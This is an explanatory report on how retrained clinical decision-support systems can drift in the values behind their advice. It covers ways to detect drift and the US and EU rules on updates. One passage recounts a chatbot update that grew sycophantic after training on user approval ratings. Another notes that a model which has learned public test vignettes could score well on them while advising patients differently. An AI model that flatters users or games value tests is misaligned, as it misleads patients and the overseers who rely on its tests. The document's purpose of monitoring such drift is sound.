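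The case for learning from overrides is strongest where the alerts are poor. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, and judged 28 of them (7.3%) clinically relevant. A filter that silenced all 382 would have spared physicians 354 irrelevant interruptions but also removed 28 useful warnings. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the 28 warnings were about, which a count of overrides doesn't show.

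*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* examined overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary-care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. About 68% of these overrides were appropriate, but the other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. A model trained on all of them would have learned from the inappropriate overrides as well.

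### Filters that hold alerts back

Some hospitals use software to decide which alerts reach their staff. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* lists machine-learning systems by Segal and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues among those in practical use. Not all such systems learn from clinicians' overrides. A filter may instead look for prescriptions that are unusual for the patient or check whether an alarm has a technical cause, and then clinicians' habits need not influence what it suppresses.

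*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) followed 445 patients with implanted heart monitors, most of whom had fainted without a known cause. The monitors send an alert when they detect an abnormal rhythm. After the clinics switched on an AI filter, the number of alerts that staff had to review fell 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509.

The filter accounts for only part of that fall. It held back 1,007 alerts, so without it staff would have had 3,516 to review, which is still 745 fewer than before. Something else must have reduced the number, such as new monitor settings or a change in the patients' condition. These figures also measure only workload, and the benefit of such a filter is much easier to count than the harm. Judging its effect on patients would require knowing how many of the 1,007 alerts showed a real abnormality and what happened to the patients concerned.

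### Modifying a tool until doctors use it

Hospital staff can also change a system by hand in response to how clinicians use it. *Improving Provider Adoption With Adaptive Clinical Decision Support Surveillance* (Khan, Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes how Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, did this in two emergency departments.

The tool helped doctors assess patients for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. It used the Wells criteria, a checklist that sorts patients into low, intermediate or high risk. The most reliable way to find a clot is a CT scan with injected dye, but the scan exposes patients to radiation and the dye can harm their kidneys. In the United States only 7% to 10% of these scans find a clot, which suggests that doctors order too many. For patients at low risk, the tool recommended a blood test first.

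The tool appeared whenever a doctor ordered one of several tests. The doctor could complete the checklist or dismiss it, and few completed it. In focus groups, doctors complained that the tool appeared when they were not considering a pulmonary embolism, and that it did not let them order a scan for patients at intermediate risk. In December 2015 the team made three changes. The tool stopped appearing for ordinary chest scans, it first asked whether the doctor was considering a pulmonary embolism, and it offered a scan for patients at intermediate risk. The table compares the months before the changes with the five months after.

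| | First hospital, before | First hospital, after | Second hospital, before | Second hospital, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in which the tool appeared | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Share of tools that doctors completed | 6.5% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 42.6% |
| Completed tools per month | 23 | 82 | 47 | 111 |

The completion rate rose mainly because doctors at the first hospital used the tool more. The tool also appeared less often, but if doctors had gone on completing 23 a month, that alone would have raised the rate only to about 8%. The study had no comparison hospital, and the team made all three changes at about the same time, so it can't show which change led doctors to use the tool more.

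The three changes also differ in what they mean for values. The first two stopped the tool from interrupting doctors who had no use for it, without changing its advice about clots. The third changed the options for a whole group of patients in the direction doctors wanted, in a tool meant partly to reduce scanning. Khan and colleagues say the literature supports either test for patients at intermediate risk. If so, the first version was too strict and the doctors were right to object. But the rise in adoption is not evidence that it was too strict, since doctors would probably also have welcomed a change that let them order unnecessary scans.

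Khan and colleagues left the tool's effect on ordering, and its overall effectiveness, to later publications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctors used to order 100 scans a month and found nine clots. After the changes, they might find nine clots with 80 scans, which would serve the tool's purpose, or ten clots with 150 scans. Adoption could have risen by the same amount in both cases. A completion rate doesn't measure whether finding one more clot was worth doing 50 more scans.

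Low adoption can go along with a good result. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Drescher and colleagues built the same criteria into the records system of another emergency department. The share of scans that found a clot rose from 9% to 12%, but the doctors resisted the tool so strongly that the hospital removed it. A tool needs adoption to do any good, but adoption is not proof of benefit, so it is better to check separately whether the tool still does what the hospital installed it to do.

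### How specialists reshaped a survival estimate

*A multi-site study of clinician perspectives* (Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) records the arguments over one tool from its conception to its use. These arguments give some evidence of what the people who change a tool are trying to achieve, which numbers such as adoption rates can't show. Between 2020 and 2024, the researchers held 76 interviews with 20 cardiologists and 14 nurse coordinators at six US heart centres. Two of the three researchers belong to the group that developed the decision-support system the tool became part of.

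The HeartMate 3 Risk Score is a tool for people with advanced heart failure who are considering an implanted pump. It estimates their chances of surviving one and two years with and without the pump. The pump can prolong life, but the operation is hard on patients, and complications are common enough that some prefer to go without it.

Early versions showed the chance of dying. The cardiologists asked the team to show the chance of surviving instead, and to put the figure without the pump first so that patients would see how much the pump improved it. Their main reason for wanting a more positive presentation was that general cardiologists often dwell on the pump's dangers, so patients arrive with too negative a view of it. Some cardiologists also wanted red, yellow and green to mark risk levels, while others feared that red would frighten patients.

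The cardiologists wanted different things. One said he never recommends a pump, because only the patient can weigh a longer life against its burdens. Another wanted patients to learn that even a very hard recovery was "well worth the benefit". The researchers worried about balance, but concluded that a "slightly positive lean" may be justifiable when patients start with an overly negative view.

None of this affected the predictions. An 80% chance of surviving is the same estimate as a 20% chance of dying, so no test of accuracy could detect the change, but the wording may influence what patients choose. The favourable wording also assumes that patients arrive with too negative a view of the pump. If general cardiologists became more favourable to it, patients would no longer arrive with that view, and the same wording would start to bias them. The values that the tool serves could then drift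 even if nobody changed its formula or its screen.

The interviews covered only clinicians, all of them specialists who believed in the treatment. When the researchers considered a randomised trial of the tool's effect on patients' decisions, the physicians objected that withholding the estimates from some patients would be unethical. Their confidence is understandable, but it made it harder to find out whether the new wording informed patients or steered them.

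Attitudes to the tool also changed. At first many of the physicians doubted its accuracy, and a published validation study did not persuade them. Most changed their minds after respected colleagues endorsed it at conferences and their own teams had used it for several months. Many had also insisted on explaining the results to patients themselves because they thought the conversation too delicate to delegate. They later passed this task to nurse coordinators, and at most of the centres it became part of a routine education session. One coordinator declined because she considered it outside her role, which ended the tool's use at that hospital. It is unclear whether patients were worse off with the coordinators, who often had more time for them.

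In the HeartMate case, people made the changes openly, gave reasons and largely agreed on the result, so it is not an example of an adaptive system drifting. It does show that clinicians' preferences can enter a tool through its wording as well as its training data, and that this is much easier to examine when someone has kept a record of the discussion.

### Three cases that people often cite

Discussions of values in medical software often cite Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The system recommended cancer treatments after learning from the judgements of that hospital's specialists. IBM then sold it to hospitals in countries such as India and South Korea, where patients, budgets and available drugs were different. Many evaluations measured how often its advice matched the local doctors' decisions. A mismatch could mean that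 the system was wrong, the local doctors were wrong, or both had made a reasonable choice for the patients they knew. The case illustrates how a product can carry one group's preferences to other places, but it is not an example of drift because those preferences were there from the start.

In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, a US supplier of health-records software, would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking payments from an opioid maker in return for alerts that would encourage doctors to prescribe opioids. This was deliberate capture by a sponsor rather than adaptation, since the alerts did what the sponsor intended. But the case shows a weakness in using acceptance as a measure, because every doctor who followed the alerts would have counted as a success. The alerts could also have caused drift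 later, since a model trained on those doctors' prescriptions would have learned the sponsor's aim as if it were the doctors' own preference.

The clearest example of users' approval shifting a system's behaviour comes from outside medicine. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, after only a few days of use. OpenAI said the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Tests before the release had looked good, and users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The update included other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

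This is close to the mechanism that worries critics of adaptive decision support. However, millions of people used ChatGPT, and its flattery was easy to recognise and share. Users would be much less likely to notice an assistant that suggested slightly fewer referrals each month. OpenAI could also restore the earlier version quickly, whereas a hospital would first have to find out that its assistant had changed.

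### Whether anyone has observed value drift

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a case, reported by Day and colleagues, that is the closest thing to direct evidence from a retrained clinical system. Their AI model, already in clinical use, had influenced how people classified cases. Those classifications then went into the retraining data and affected how well the updated model seemed to perform. So the feedback loop that earlier researchers simulated does occur in practice, at least in this form. Kopanitsa cites the same work under a title that describes the loop as an unforeseen result of the algorithm's success, which fits the idea that useful advice is the most likely to end up in later training data.

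Day and colleagues' case concerns classification, where an independent expert could usually supply the right answer. It shows that a model can influence the people whose judgments it is trained on, but not that the model came to favour one harm or one group of patients over another.

To observe value drift, a study would need a record of how the advice traded one harm against another at two times, and clinicians' considered judgement of the difference. None of the studies of deployed systems described here has both. Kolla and colleagues counted errors over several years, but in a model that nobody changed, and they did not ask clinicians what balance of errors they wanted. Khan and colleagues changed a tool's advice at doctors' request, but reported only how often doctors used the tool. Dexter and colleagues asked clinicians what a tool should convey, but the tool did not learn from its use.

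The separate parts of the process are better documented than the whole. They probably combine at least sometimes when a hospital retrains a system on its clinicians' decisions, but these studies don't show how often this happens or how far it shifts the system's advice. An absence of reported cases would be weak evidence against value drift, because hospitals that measure only accuracy and acceptance could have it without recording it.

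## How drift in values can be detected

Most checks that hospitals already run on decision support can detect changes in patients, records or error rates, but not whether the advice has begun to prioritise avoiding one harm over another. To detect that, a hospital has to compare the system's recommendations with something that has not changed, such as an earlier version, a guideline or a fixed set of test cases.

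### Inputs, accuracy and calibration

The earliest warning comes from a model's input data. Software can compare this month's ages, blood results and missing values with those from when the hospital approved the model, without waiting for patient outcomes. A large difference suggests that the patients or records differ from those the model was trained on. But this check does not examine the model's output, so it would not detect that a retrained version gives the same patients different advice.

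Hospitals can check a model's accuracy and calibration only once outcomes are known. They can plot the outcomes on a control chart, a graph of one measure over time with a line at the expected value and limits on either side, usually three standard deviations away. If a model gives each of 400 patients a month a 20% risk of some event, about 80 should have it. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8, so the limits are 56 and 104, and the hospital should investigate a month with 110 events. A small, lasting change takes longer to detect. If the true risk rises to 22%, there will be about 88 events a month, well inside the limits. But over a year the excess adds up to 96 events, about three and a half standard deviations of the yearly total. For this reason, some charts plot the running sum of the differences between observed and expected events.

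When a system's warnings prompt treatment that works, these charts make the model seem to overestimate risk. Care that improves for other reasons can have a similar effect. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model that predicts readmission to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the last year they studied, the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions seemed to be falling, which could mean that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions or that the model's calibration had worsened.

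The choice of measure matters too. Another Vanderbilt model estimates the risk that a patient will think about or attempt suicide within 30 days. Its team tracked how many flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. In February 2021 the monthly median jumped from 19 to 136. The hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, and in the original group the number was only 22. Davis and colleagues think the higher number may still be acceptable, but the hospital should reconsider the burden of screening. This measure reflects values more directly than the AUC does, because it expresses a trade-off between staff time and the chance of preventing a suicide.

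Even a well-chosen total can hide value drift. For the triage tool that came to miss confused older patients instead of younger ones with chest pain, a chart of all misses would stay flat at 20 a week, while separate charts for the two groups would show the older patients' misses rising from 10 to 18. But more charts mean more false alarms. A hospital that keeps 20 monthly charts and investigates every point more than two standard deviations from the chart's average can expect about 11 false alarms a year. With limits at three standard deviations, it can expect fewer than one but will be slower to notice a real change. Small hospitals may have too few patients in each group to tell drift from noise, and Davis and colleagues suggest that they could pool their monitoring. Hospitals also cannot chart groups that their records do not identify, such as patients who fear a stroke more than a bleed.

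### Override rates

Override data are available immediately, but a falling override rate is easy to mistake for success. In this invented example, the rate falls from 40% to 25% for three different reasons. All numbers are for 100 patients eligible for a treatment.

| Situation | Recommendations shown | Overridden | Override rate | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40 | 40% | 60 |
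| Later, if the advice has improved | 100 | 25 | 25% | 75 |
| Later, if clinicians accept it blindly | 100 | 25 | 25% | 75 |
| Later, if the system has dropped 20 recommendations that clinicians always rejected | 80 | 20 | 25% | 60 |

Hospitals can detect when the system has stopped giving some advice by counting its recommendations per 100 eligible patients, which the override rate doesn't show. In the last row, the override rate looks better because the system makes fewer recommendations, but clinicians accept exactly as many as before. Improved advice and blind acceptance produce identical counts, so hospitals still need an independent review or planted errors to tell them apart.

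Davis and colleagues note that clinicians may recognise a failing tool before performance monitoring detects the problem. Yet override rates gave no clear sign of the loss of calibration in Kopanitsa's ward and sepsis systems. These findings are compatible if clinicians notice problems but their overrides don't show what they noticed. A short message such as "it has stopped suggesting referral for my older patients" is more useful than hundreds of unexplained dismissals, so hospitals need a place for staff to send such messages and someone to read them.

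### Comparing versions on the same patients

A silent run lets a hospital try a new version on live patient records without showing clinicians its advice. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe software for this at Stanford Health Care in California in *DEPLOYR*. For five weeks in early 2023, they silently ran 12 new models that predicted whether the results of common blood tests would be abnormal. Each model made its prediction when a clinician signed an order for the test.

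Corbin and colleagues found that all 12 models had a lower AUC on live patients than on past records. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.69 for white blood cell counts, but only from 0.80 to 0.79 for calcium. They suggest several reasons, including changes in the data over time and information that seemed available in the archive but was missing when the clinician placed the order. The cloud computing cost less than $300, but the hospital also needed engineers and data scientists to run the system.

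These were new models rather than successive versions of one, so the results are not evidence about drift. But a hospital could use the same method to compare a retrained model's advice with that of the model in use, without waiting for outcomes. If the current blood-thinner tool recommends treatment for 70 of 100 patients who have fallen and the new version for 40, doctors can read the cases on which the two disagree before the new version affects anyone. The hospital should also compare the new version with the one it originally approved, to guard against bio-creep.

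A silent run can't show how clinicians would respond to the new version's advice. The version already in use also still affects who gets treated during the run, and therefore the outcomes the hospital would use to judge the new one.

### Patients for whom no score is shown

A hospital can withhold the score for some patients to learn what happens without the system's influence. The DEPLOYR software can choose these patients at random. The hospital can use their outcomes to measure how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its score, and a statistical correction can make the results represent all patients.

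Hiding scores raises an ethical problem because some patients whose scores are hidden may miss a treatment they needed. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year have a 40% risk of a complication, that a drug would halve it, and that doctors would not give the drug without seeing the score. Hiding one score in ten would cause about 20 extra complications a year. The hospital could instead hide only one in 50 of these patients' scores, and more of the scores of low-risk patients. That would cause about four extra complications a year, which is still serious, and the analysis would count each high-risk patient with a hidden score as 50 people.

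Corbin and colleagues say that random assignment may be appropriate under equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about whether patients who get the tool will do better. Equipoise is more likely when a tool is new. Once a trial has shown that the tool helps, withholding it only to keep the monitoring accurate is hard to defend. The cardiologists who worked on the HeartMate score objected even to a first trial.

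If a tool shows an alert only above a threshold, comparing the outcomes of patients who score just above it with those of patients who score just below it gives an estimate of the alert's effect. The two groups differ little, but only the first triggers alerts. This method does not hide any alert that staff would normally see. However, the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, so it gives no information about those at the highest risk.

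The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a trial design in which researchers stop using an algorithm for one group of patients when there are signs that it harms them. These patients return to ordinary care while the algorithm stays in use for other groups. The developers then retrain it on records from the pause, which its advice has not influenced.

### Advice that has disappeared

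An audit against guidelines can reveal a recommendation that every recent version has stopped making, which these comparisons may miss. Staff take a sample of patients who qualify for a treatment under a published guideline, run their records through the system, and count how often it recommends the treatment. For the heart-failure drug in the earlier example, they might find that the first version would have recommended it for 170 of 200 eligible patients and the current version for 60. Clinicians could then read the 110 cases in which the advice disappeared.

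The main advantage of this audit over override monitoring is that it doesn't depend on what clinicians accepted. However, the guideline it relies on may be out of date or may not cover patients with only weeks to live, so some of the 110 omissions could be improvements. A hospital should therefore use the gap to choose cases for review rather than automatically restore the old advice.

### How Scotland planned to replace a score already in use

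The SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and general practitioners (GPs) can use it to plan extra care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13. Liley, Bohner and colleagues developed version 4 from the 2013–2018 records of about 4.8 million people (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024).

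Throughout those years, GPs across Scotland could see version 3 and act on it, so version 4 might underestimate the risk of patients whom extra care had kept out of hospital. Because access was nationwide, Liley and colleagues had no comparison group to show what would have happened without version 3.

Ideally, they write, a GP would act on version 3's score and then on version 4's. They considered this impractical and proposed giving GPs only the higher of the two scores. In an invented example, a patient whose risk fell from 30% to 15% because of extra care might score 30% on version 3 and 15% on version 4. The GP would see 30%, and the patient would probably keep the extra care. Another patient, with new risk factors that only version 4 included, might score 10% on version 3 and 25% on version 4, and the GP would see 25%.

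In tests, using the higher score slightly worsened the AUC and calibration. That loss seems acceptable, but the rule also contains a value judgement, since it treats missing someone who needs help as worse than offering help to someone who doesn't. GPs have limited time, so a patient whose score is too high may take another patient's place. If later versions followed the same rule, taking the highest of three or four scores would push the estimates up further.

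Version 4 also changed what the score predicts, from an emergency admission in version 3 to an emergency admission or death. Deaths without an earlier admission that year made up about 5% of these events. Liley and colleagues explain that counting such deaths as "no admission" would have treated dying at home as a good result and could have given low scores to people at risk of sudden death. Outsiders can assess this deliberate change in values because the researchers wrote down the alternatives and their reasons. They could not have detected it from an accuracy chart that simply switched to the new definition.

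### Rerunning value vignettes

The most direct test is to give every version of a system the same set of value vignettes. For a risk score, the equivalent is to run every version on the same invented patient records and record which patients cross the alert threshold.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital has 100 vignettes in which a patient's autonomy conflicts with another value, such as preventing harm. After an update, 75 answers stay the same, 20 switch away from the option that preserves autonomy, and 5 switch towards it. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing paired yes-or-no answers, uses only the 25 answers that changed. If the update had no overall leaning, each of these would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

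(20 − 5)² / (20 + 5) = 9,

and a value at least this large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000 (*p* ≈ 0.003). The hospital can be fairly confident that the balance has moved.

The test detects only a net shift. If 12 answers had moved away from autonomy and 13 towards it, the statistic would be 0.04 and the test would show no significant shift, even though a quarter of the advice had changed. The update might have made the system more deferential to young patients and less to old ones, so someone has to read the switched cases whatever the *p*-value is.

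Comparing each version only with the one before can also miss gradual drift. If each of five updates moved four answers away from autonomy and one towards it, each comparison would give a statistic of 1.8 (*p* ≈ 0.18), which most people would dismiss as chance. If no answer switched twice, comparing the last version with the original would show 20 answers moved away from autonomy and 5 towards it, the same counts as before.

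Language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the hospital should ask each version of the model every question several times and compare the most frequent answers. It should also repeat the test on a schedule, since a supplier may replace the underlying model without announcing it. The vignettes need to describe substantially different cases, because 20 variations of one story about a feeding tube provide little more evidence than one.

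A statistically significant change does not prove harm. In the 20 cases that moved away from autonomy, the old version may have deferred to patients who had not understood what they were refusing, in which case the new advice could be better. A panel should judge whether it is. The system's maker may take part, but the panel should also include clinicians who don't use the system and patients like those in the vignettes. The panel should see the old and new answers without knowing which is which, since people may assume that the newer one is better. When the patients and clinicians disagree, the hospital should record the disagreement instead of averaging their judgments.

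The panel needs to answer the vignettes again from time to time, because medical opinion changes too. Its earlier answers are worth keeping for comparison. If the clinicians' answers have shifted in the same direction as those of the system they use, and outsiders' answers have not, the system may have influenced the people the hospital relies on to check it.

### A label for values and a log of use

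Goldberg and colleagues propose a label, called "Values In the Model", that would publish the results of such tests. The proposal comes from RAISE, a project on responsible AI in healthcare, and Isaac Kohane led the work, according to the University of Minnesota. The label would have two main sources. Developers would disclose any viewpoint they had built in, such as training a system to recommend more procedures for a hospital that charges for each one, and independent tests would show how the system actually resolves conflicts between values.

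For these tests, clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would answer a large library of vignettes. The label would show how closely the system's answers match each group's. A tool's answer on whether to scan a man with back pain might match that of most insurers but differ from that of most patients. A hospital could still buy the tool, but its doctors would know what to watch for. The label would also separate decisions about money and resources from decisions about what is best for one patient.

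A label describes only the version that the testers examined. For an adaptive system, it would need to carry a version number and a date, and to lapse when the maker retrained the model or the hospital changed its standing instructions. Otherwise it could give false reassurance.

Public vignettes also often end up in the training data of later language models, as Goldberg and colleagues recognise. A model that has learned the expected answers could do well on the test and still advise real patients differently. The researchers recommend refreshing the library periodically, but new questions make it harder to compare results from year to year. One solution is to run the old and new sets on the same version of the model. Some vignettes can also be kept private to check for leakage. If a model agreed with the panel on 90 of 100 public cases but only 70 of 100 private ones of similar difficulty,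 a likely explanation would be that the public cases had leaked into its training data.

Goldberg and colleagues would combine the label with MedLog, a system for recording how AI tools behave in practice. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes MedLog as a standard record that a computer creates whenever a model interacts with a person, another program or an automated process. Each record has nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. A hospital could use these records to look up which version of a model advised which doctor about which patient, what the doctor did and what happened next.

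The developers tried MedLog in four settings in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. The records showed that a model for predicting whether patients would attend their appointments became less accurate during severe weather, and that laboratory testing increased after another model warned that intensive-care patients were deteriorating. The second finding is more relevant here because anyone retraining a model needs to know how its advice changed care. MedLog can save storage by keeping only a sample of records, chosen by risk. A hospital looking for suppressed advice should make sure the sample includes cases in which the system ran and recommended nothing.

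### Release rules with a separate alarm

Measurements do not protect anyone until somebody acts on them. AEGIS, which Afdideh and colleagues developed at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm and published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, turns them into decisions by fixed rules. After each retraining, it gives the new version one of four decisions:

| Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|
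| Reject | Performance is below a safety limit |
| Clinical review | Performance is only just above the limit, or has fallen too far below a fixed reference |
| Conditional approval | The incoming data have changed moderately, or there is a concern about matters such as fairness |
| Approve | The new version passes every check |

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs badly on the latest batch of records or if the data have changed drastically. A new version can therefore be approved while the alarm indicates that the old one is no longer safe, which is a reason to switch sooner. The worst result is a rejection together with an alarm, because the hospital then has no version it can safely use.

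Afdideh and colleagues first tested the rules on a sepsis model, using public records of 20,336 patients from one hospital and further records from a second. They set aside 4,067 patients as a fixed test set. The rules approved the original model and its first five retrained versions, for which the researchers used ordinary records from the first hospital. In the next five rounds, they mostly added records that they had chosen or altered to provoke particular decisions:

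| Round | Records added | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.72 | 0.93 | Approve | No |
| 6 | From the second hospital | 0.81 | 0.88 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean, but with second-hospital records now in the training data | 0.70 | 0.95 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 with extreme values | 0.70 | 0.96 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean | 0.82 | 0.86 | Approve | No |
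| 10 | 25,000 with corrupted values and outcomes | 0.43 | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

In round 10 the model missed 57 of every 100 patients with sepsis. The AUC stayed between 0.91 and 0.92 in every round, so a hospital that watched only the AUC would have seen almost no sign of these misses.

The rules are less likely to catch other shifts in the balance of errors. The comparison with the fixed reference covers sensitivity, so it did not stop the round 9 version, which was approved despite raising many more false alarms. Round 8 had slightly lower sensitivity than round 7, yet the rules approved it and sent round 7 to clinicians for review. Afdideh and colleagues report that a simpler set of rules, without the alarm, would have sent round 8 for review as well. They also describe the differences between patient groups as small, but sensitivity differed by up to 12 percentage points between age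 groups or sexes. That means up to 12 more missed cases in every 100, and clinicians and patients are the ones to judge whether that is small.

The engineered sepsis rounds show only that the rules work as written. A better test of detection compared unaltered records from the two hospitals. The software measured the share of 34 inputs whose distribution had changed, and issued a warning when that share reached 30%. It issued warnings for 11% of batches of 200 patients from the second hospital and for every batch of 500, with no false alarms. It measures only inputs, so it cannot detect a change in how they relate to outcomes, let alone a change in values.

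The second test used a model that outlines tumours on brain scans from 2,601 people, with real differences between groups of patients. Over 12 rounds of retraining, the rules approved five versions, two of them with an alarm, and rejected seven. The version in round 11 scored 0.71 for overlap with the correct outline, above the safety limit of 0.68, but the rules rejected it to guard against bio-creep, because an already approved version had scored 0.74.

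It also favours the patients in the fixed test set, so the choice of test set partly decides whose care the rules protect. Between rounds 7 and 11, the score on the newest batch of scans rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while the score on the fixed set fell. The batches differed, so the rise may not be a true improvement. But a hospital whose patients increasingly resembled the newest batch might have preferred a version that the rules rejected.

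Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative and stress that they have not evaluated the system clinically. They also suggest that makers could add limits on fairness and on how far a model's reasoning has changed. Makers could limit changes in vignette answers in the same way. For example, a net shift of more than ten in 100 answers from the approved version could trigger clinical review, so that people would make the decision even when every measure of accuracy had improved.

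### Going back to an earlier version

When a review finds drift, the quickest remedy is usually rollback, which means restoring an earlier version. The hospital or supplier must have stored that version in full, including its alert thresholds, standing instructions and any memory of past conversations. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for governing clinical AI, keeps a register of such settings, logs every change and provides a way to reverse it. New versions must pass tests and a silent run before they gain more autonomy. *A spatiotemporal state-inference framework for adaptive immunotherapy in glioblastoma*, which proposes an adaptive system for brain cancer, also calls for version control, rollback and specifying in advance what should trigger an update.

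Afdideh and colleagues propose running stored, validated older versions of a system silently beside the current one and watching for sudden disagreement, especially about particular groups of patients. They intend this mainly to catch deliberate tampering with training data, and they have not tested it. The same comparison could also reveal value drift, since two equally accurate versions may still disagree about whom to treat.

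Restoring an earlier version of the model is not enough if the records that caused the drift remain in the training data. In the AEGIS sepsis test, new records joined the training data whatever decision the rules produced about the model, so the 25,000 corrupted records would still be there for the next retraining. A hospital needs to mark such records and exclude them. An old version may also fit current patients poorly because it was calibrated in an earlier period. It should go through the same checks as a new one, and if no version passes, clinicians will have to work without the tool for a while. If an assistant runs on another company's model, the older version may no longer exist.

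Rolling the system back to an earlier version changes only its future advice. If the hospital has logged which version was used for each patient, it can also search for patients who went untreated because of the drifted version's advice. Some of those who were not given a blood thinner will not yet have had a stroke, and their doctors can invite them back to discuss taking the drug.

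## Rules and responsibilities for systems that change

Rollback comes too late for some patients, so it is better to check a new version before it reaches any of them. Whether the law requires this check depends mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device and on who changed it.

### Change plans in the United States

The maker of a medical device generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also let makers describe future changes in their original application, in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying each time.

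The FDA explains what such a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 edition, which is the current one, keeps the same three parts:

1. a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set in advance
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

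Under the 2024 text, a plan can cover manual changes and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". US rules therefore do not require a device to stay locked, although few makers have obtained any plan.

The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan can face legal action. For example, if the maker releases a version that failed the plan's tests, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

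The FDA recommends testing on patients who resemble those the device is intended for in traits such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease, generally at hospitals that did not supply the training data. It also recommends that the labelling tell users that there is a plan for updating the device and that updates may alter its performance. As changes take effect, the maker should describe them and summarise how well the device now performs, though it can withhold trade secrets.

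One provision gives some protection against bio-creep. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to an older device. If the older device has a change plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version of the older one that it authorised before any planned changes. But once the FDA has cleared a changed version in a later application, that version can also serve as the comparator.

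### Decision support that escapes device review

In 2016 Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, and replaced a 2022 version on 6 January, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

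- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

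None of these conditions concerns whether the software learns. A tool that retrained itself every night could meet all four, though the last should be harder to meet because a doctor who understood the basis for the tool's advice in March may not understand it in June.

The 2026 guidance also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers only one recommendation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase the agency does not define. People may disagree about whether more than one option is appropriate for an 84-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and a history of falls. A tool that had drifted towards withholding blood thinners could present its advice as the only reasonable choice.

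Whether software counts as a medical device can also depend on how soon the event it predicts would occur. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* describes an FDA example in which software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established data, such as blood pressure and smoking history, can stay outside device review, but becomes a device if it predicts an imminent event. By that reasoning, a sepsis warning is probably a device, while the blood-thinner tool may not be.

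Tools that hospitals build for their own use, which AMIA calls "self-developed", are another gap. General-purpose chatbots can also escape review if their makers do not intend them for medical use, even when doctors consult them about patients. The FDA has issued a discussion paper on generative AI that does count as a device, but such a paper creates no duties. The FDA is inviting comments until 19 October 2026, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

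From January 2025, a separate federal rule, HTI-1, required makers of certified health-record systems to tell users about the predictive tools they supplied, including the intended use, the methods for checking validity and fairness, and the schedule for updates. It set no minimum standard for the tools themselves. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so hospitals should ask for the same information in their contracts rather than depend on the rule.

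### European rules and their dates

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that such software is at least class IIa (moderate risk), and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Before the software can be sold, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the legal requirements.

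The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need this independent check. But a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). As of December 2026, makers of clinical AI therefore still answer mainly to medical-device law.

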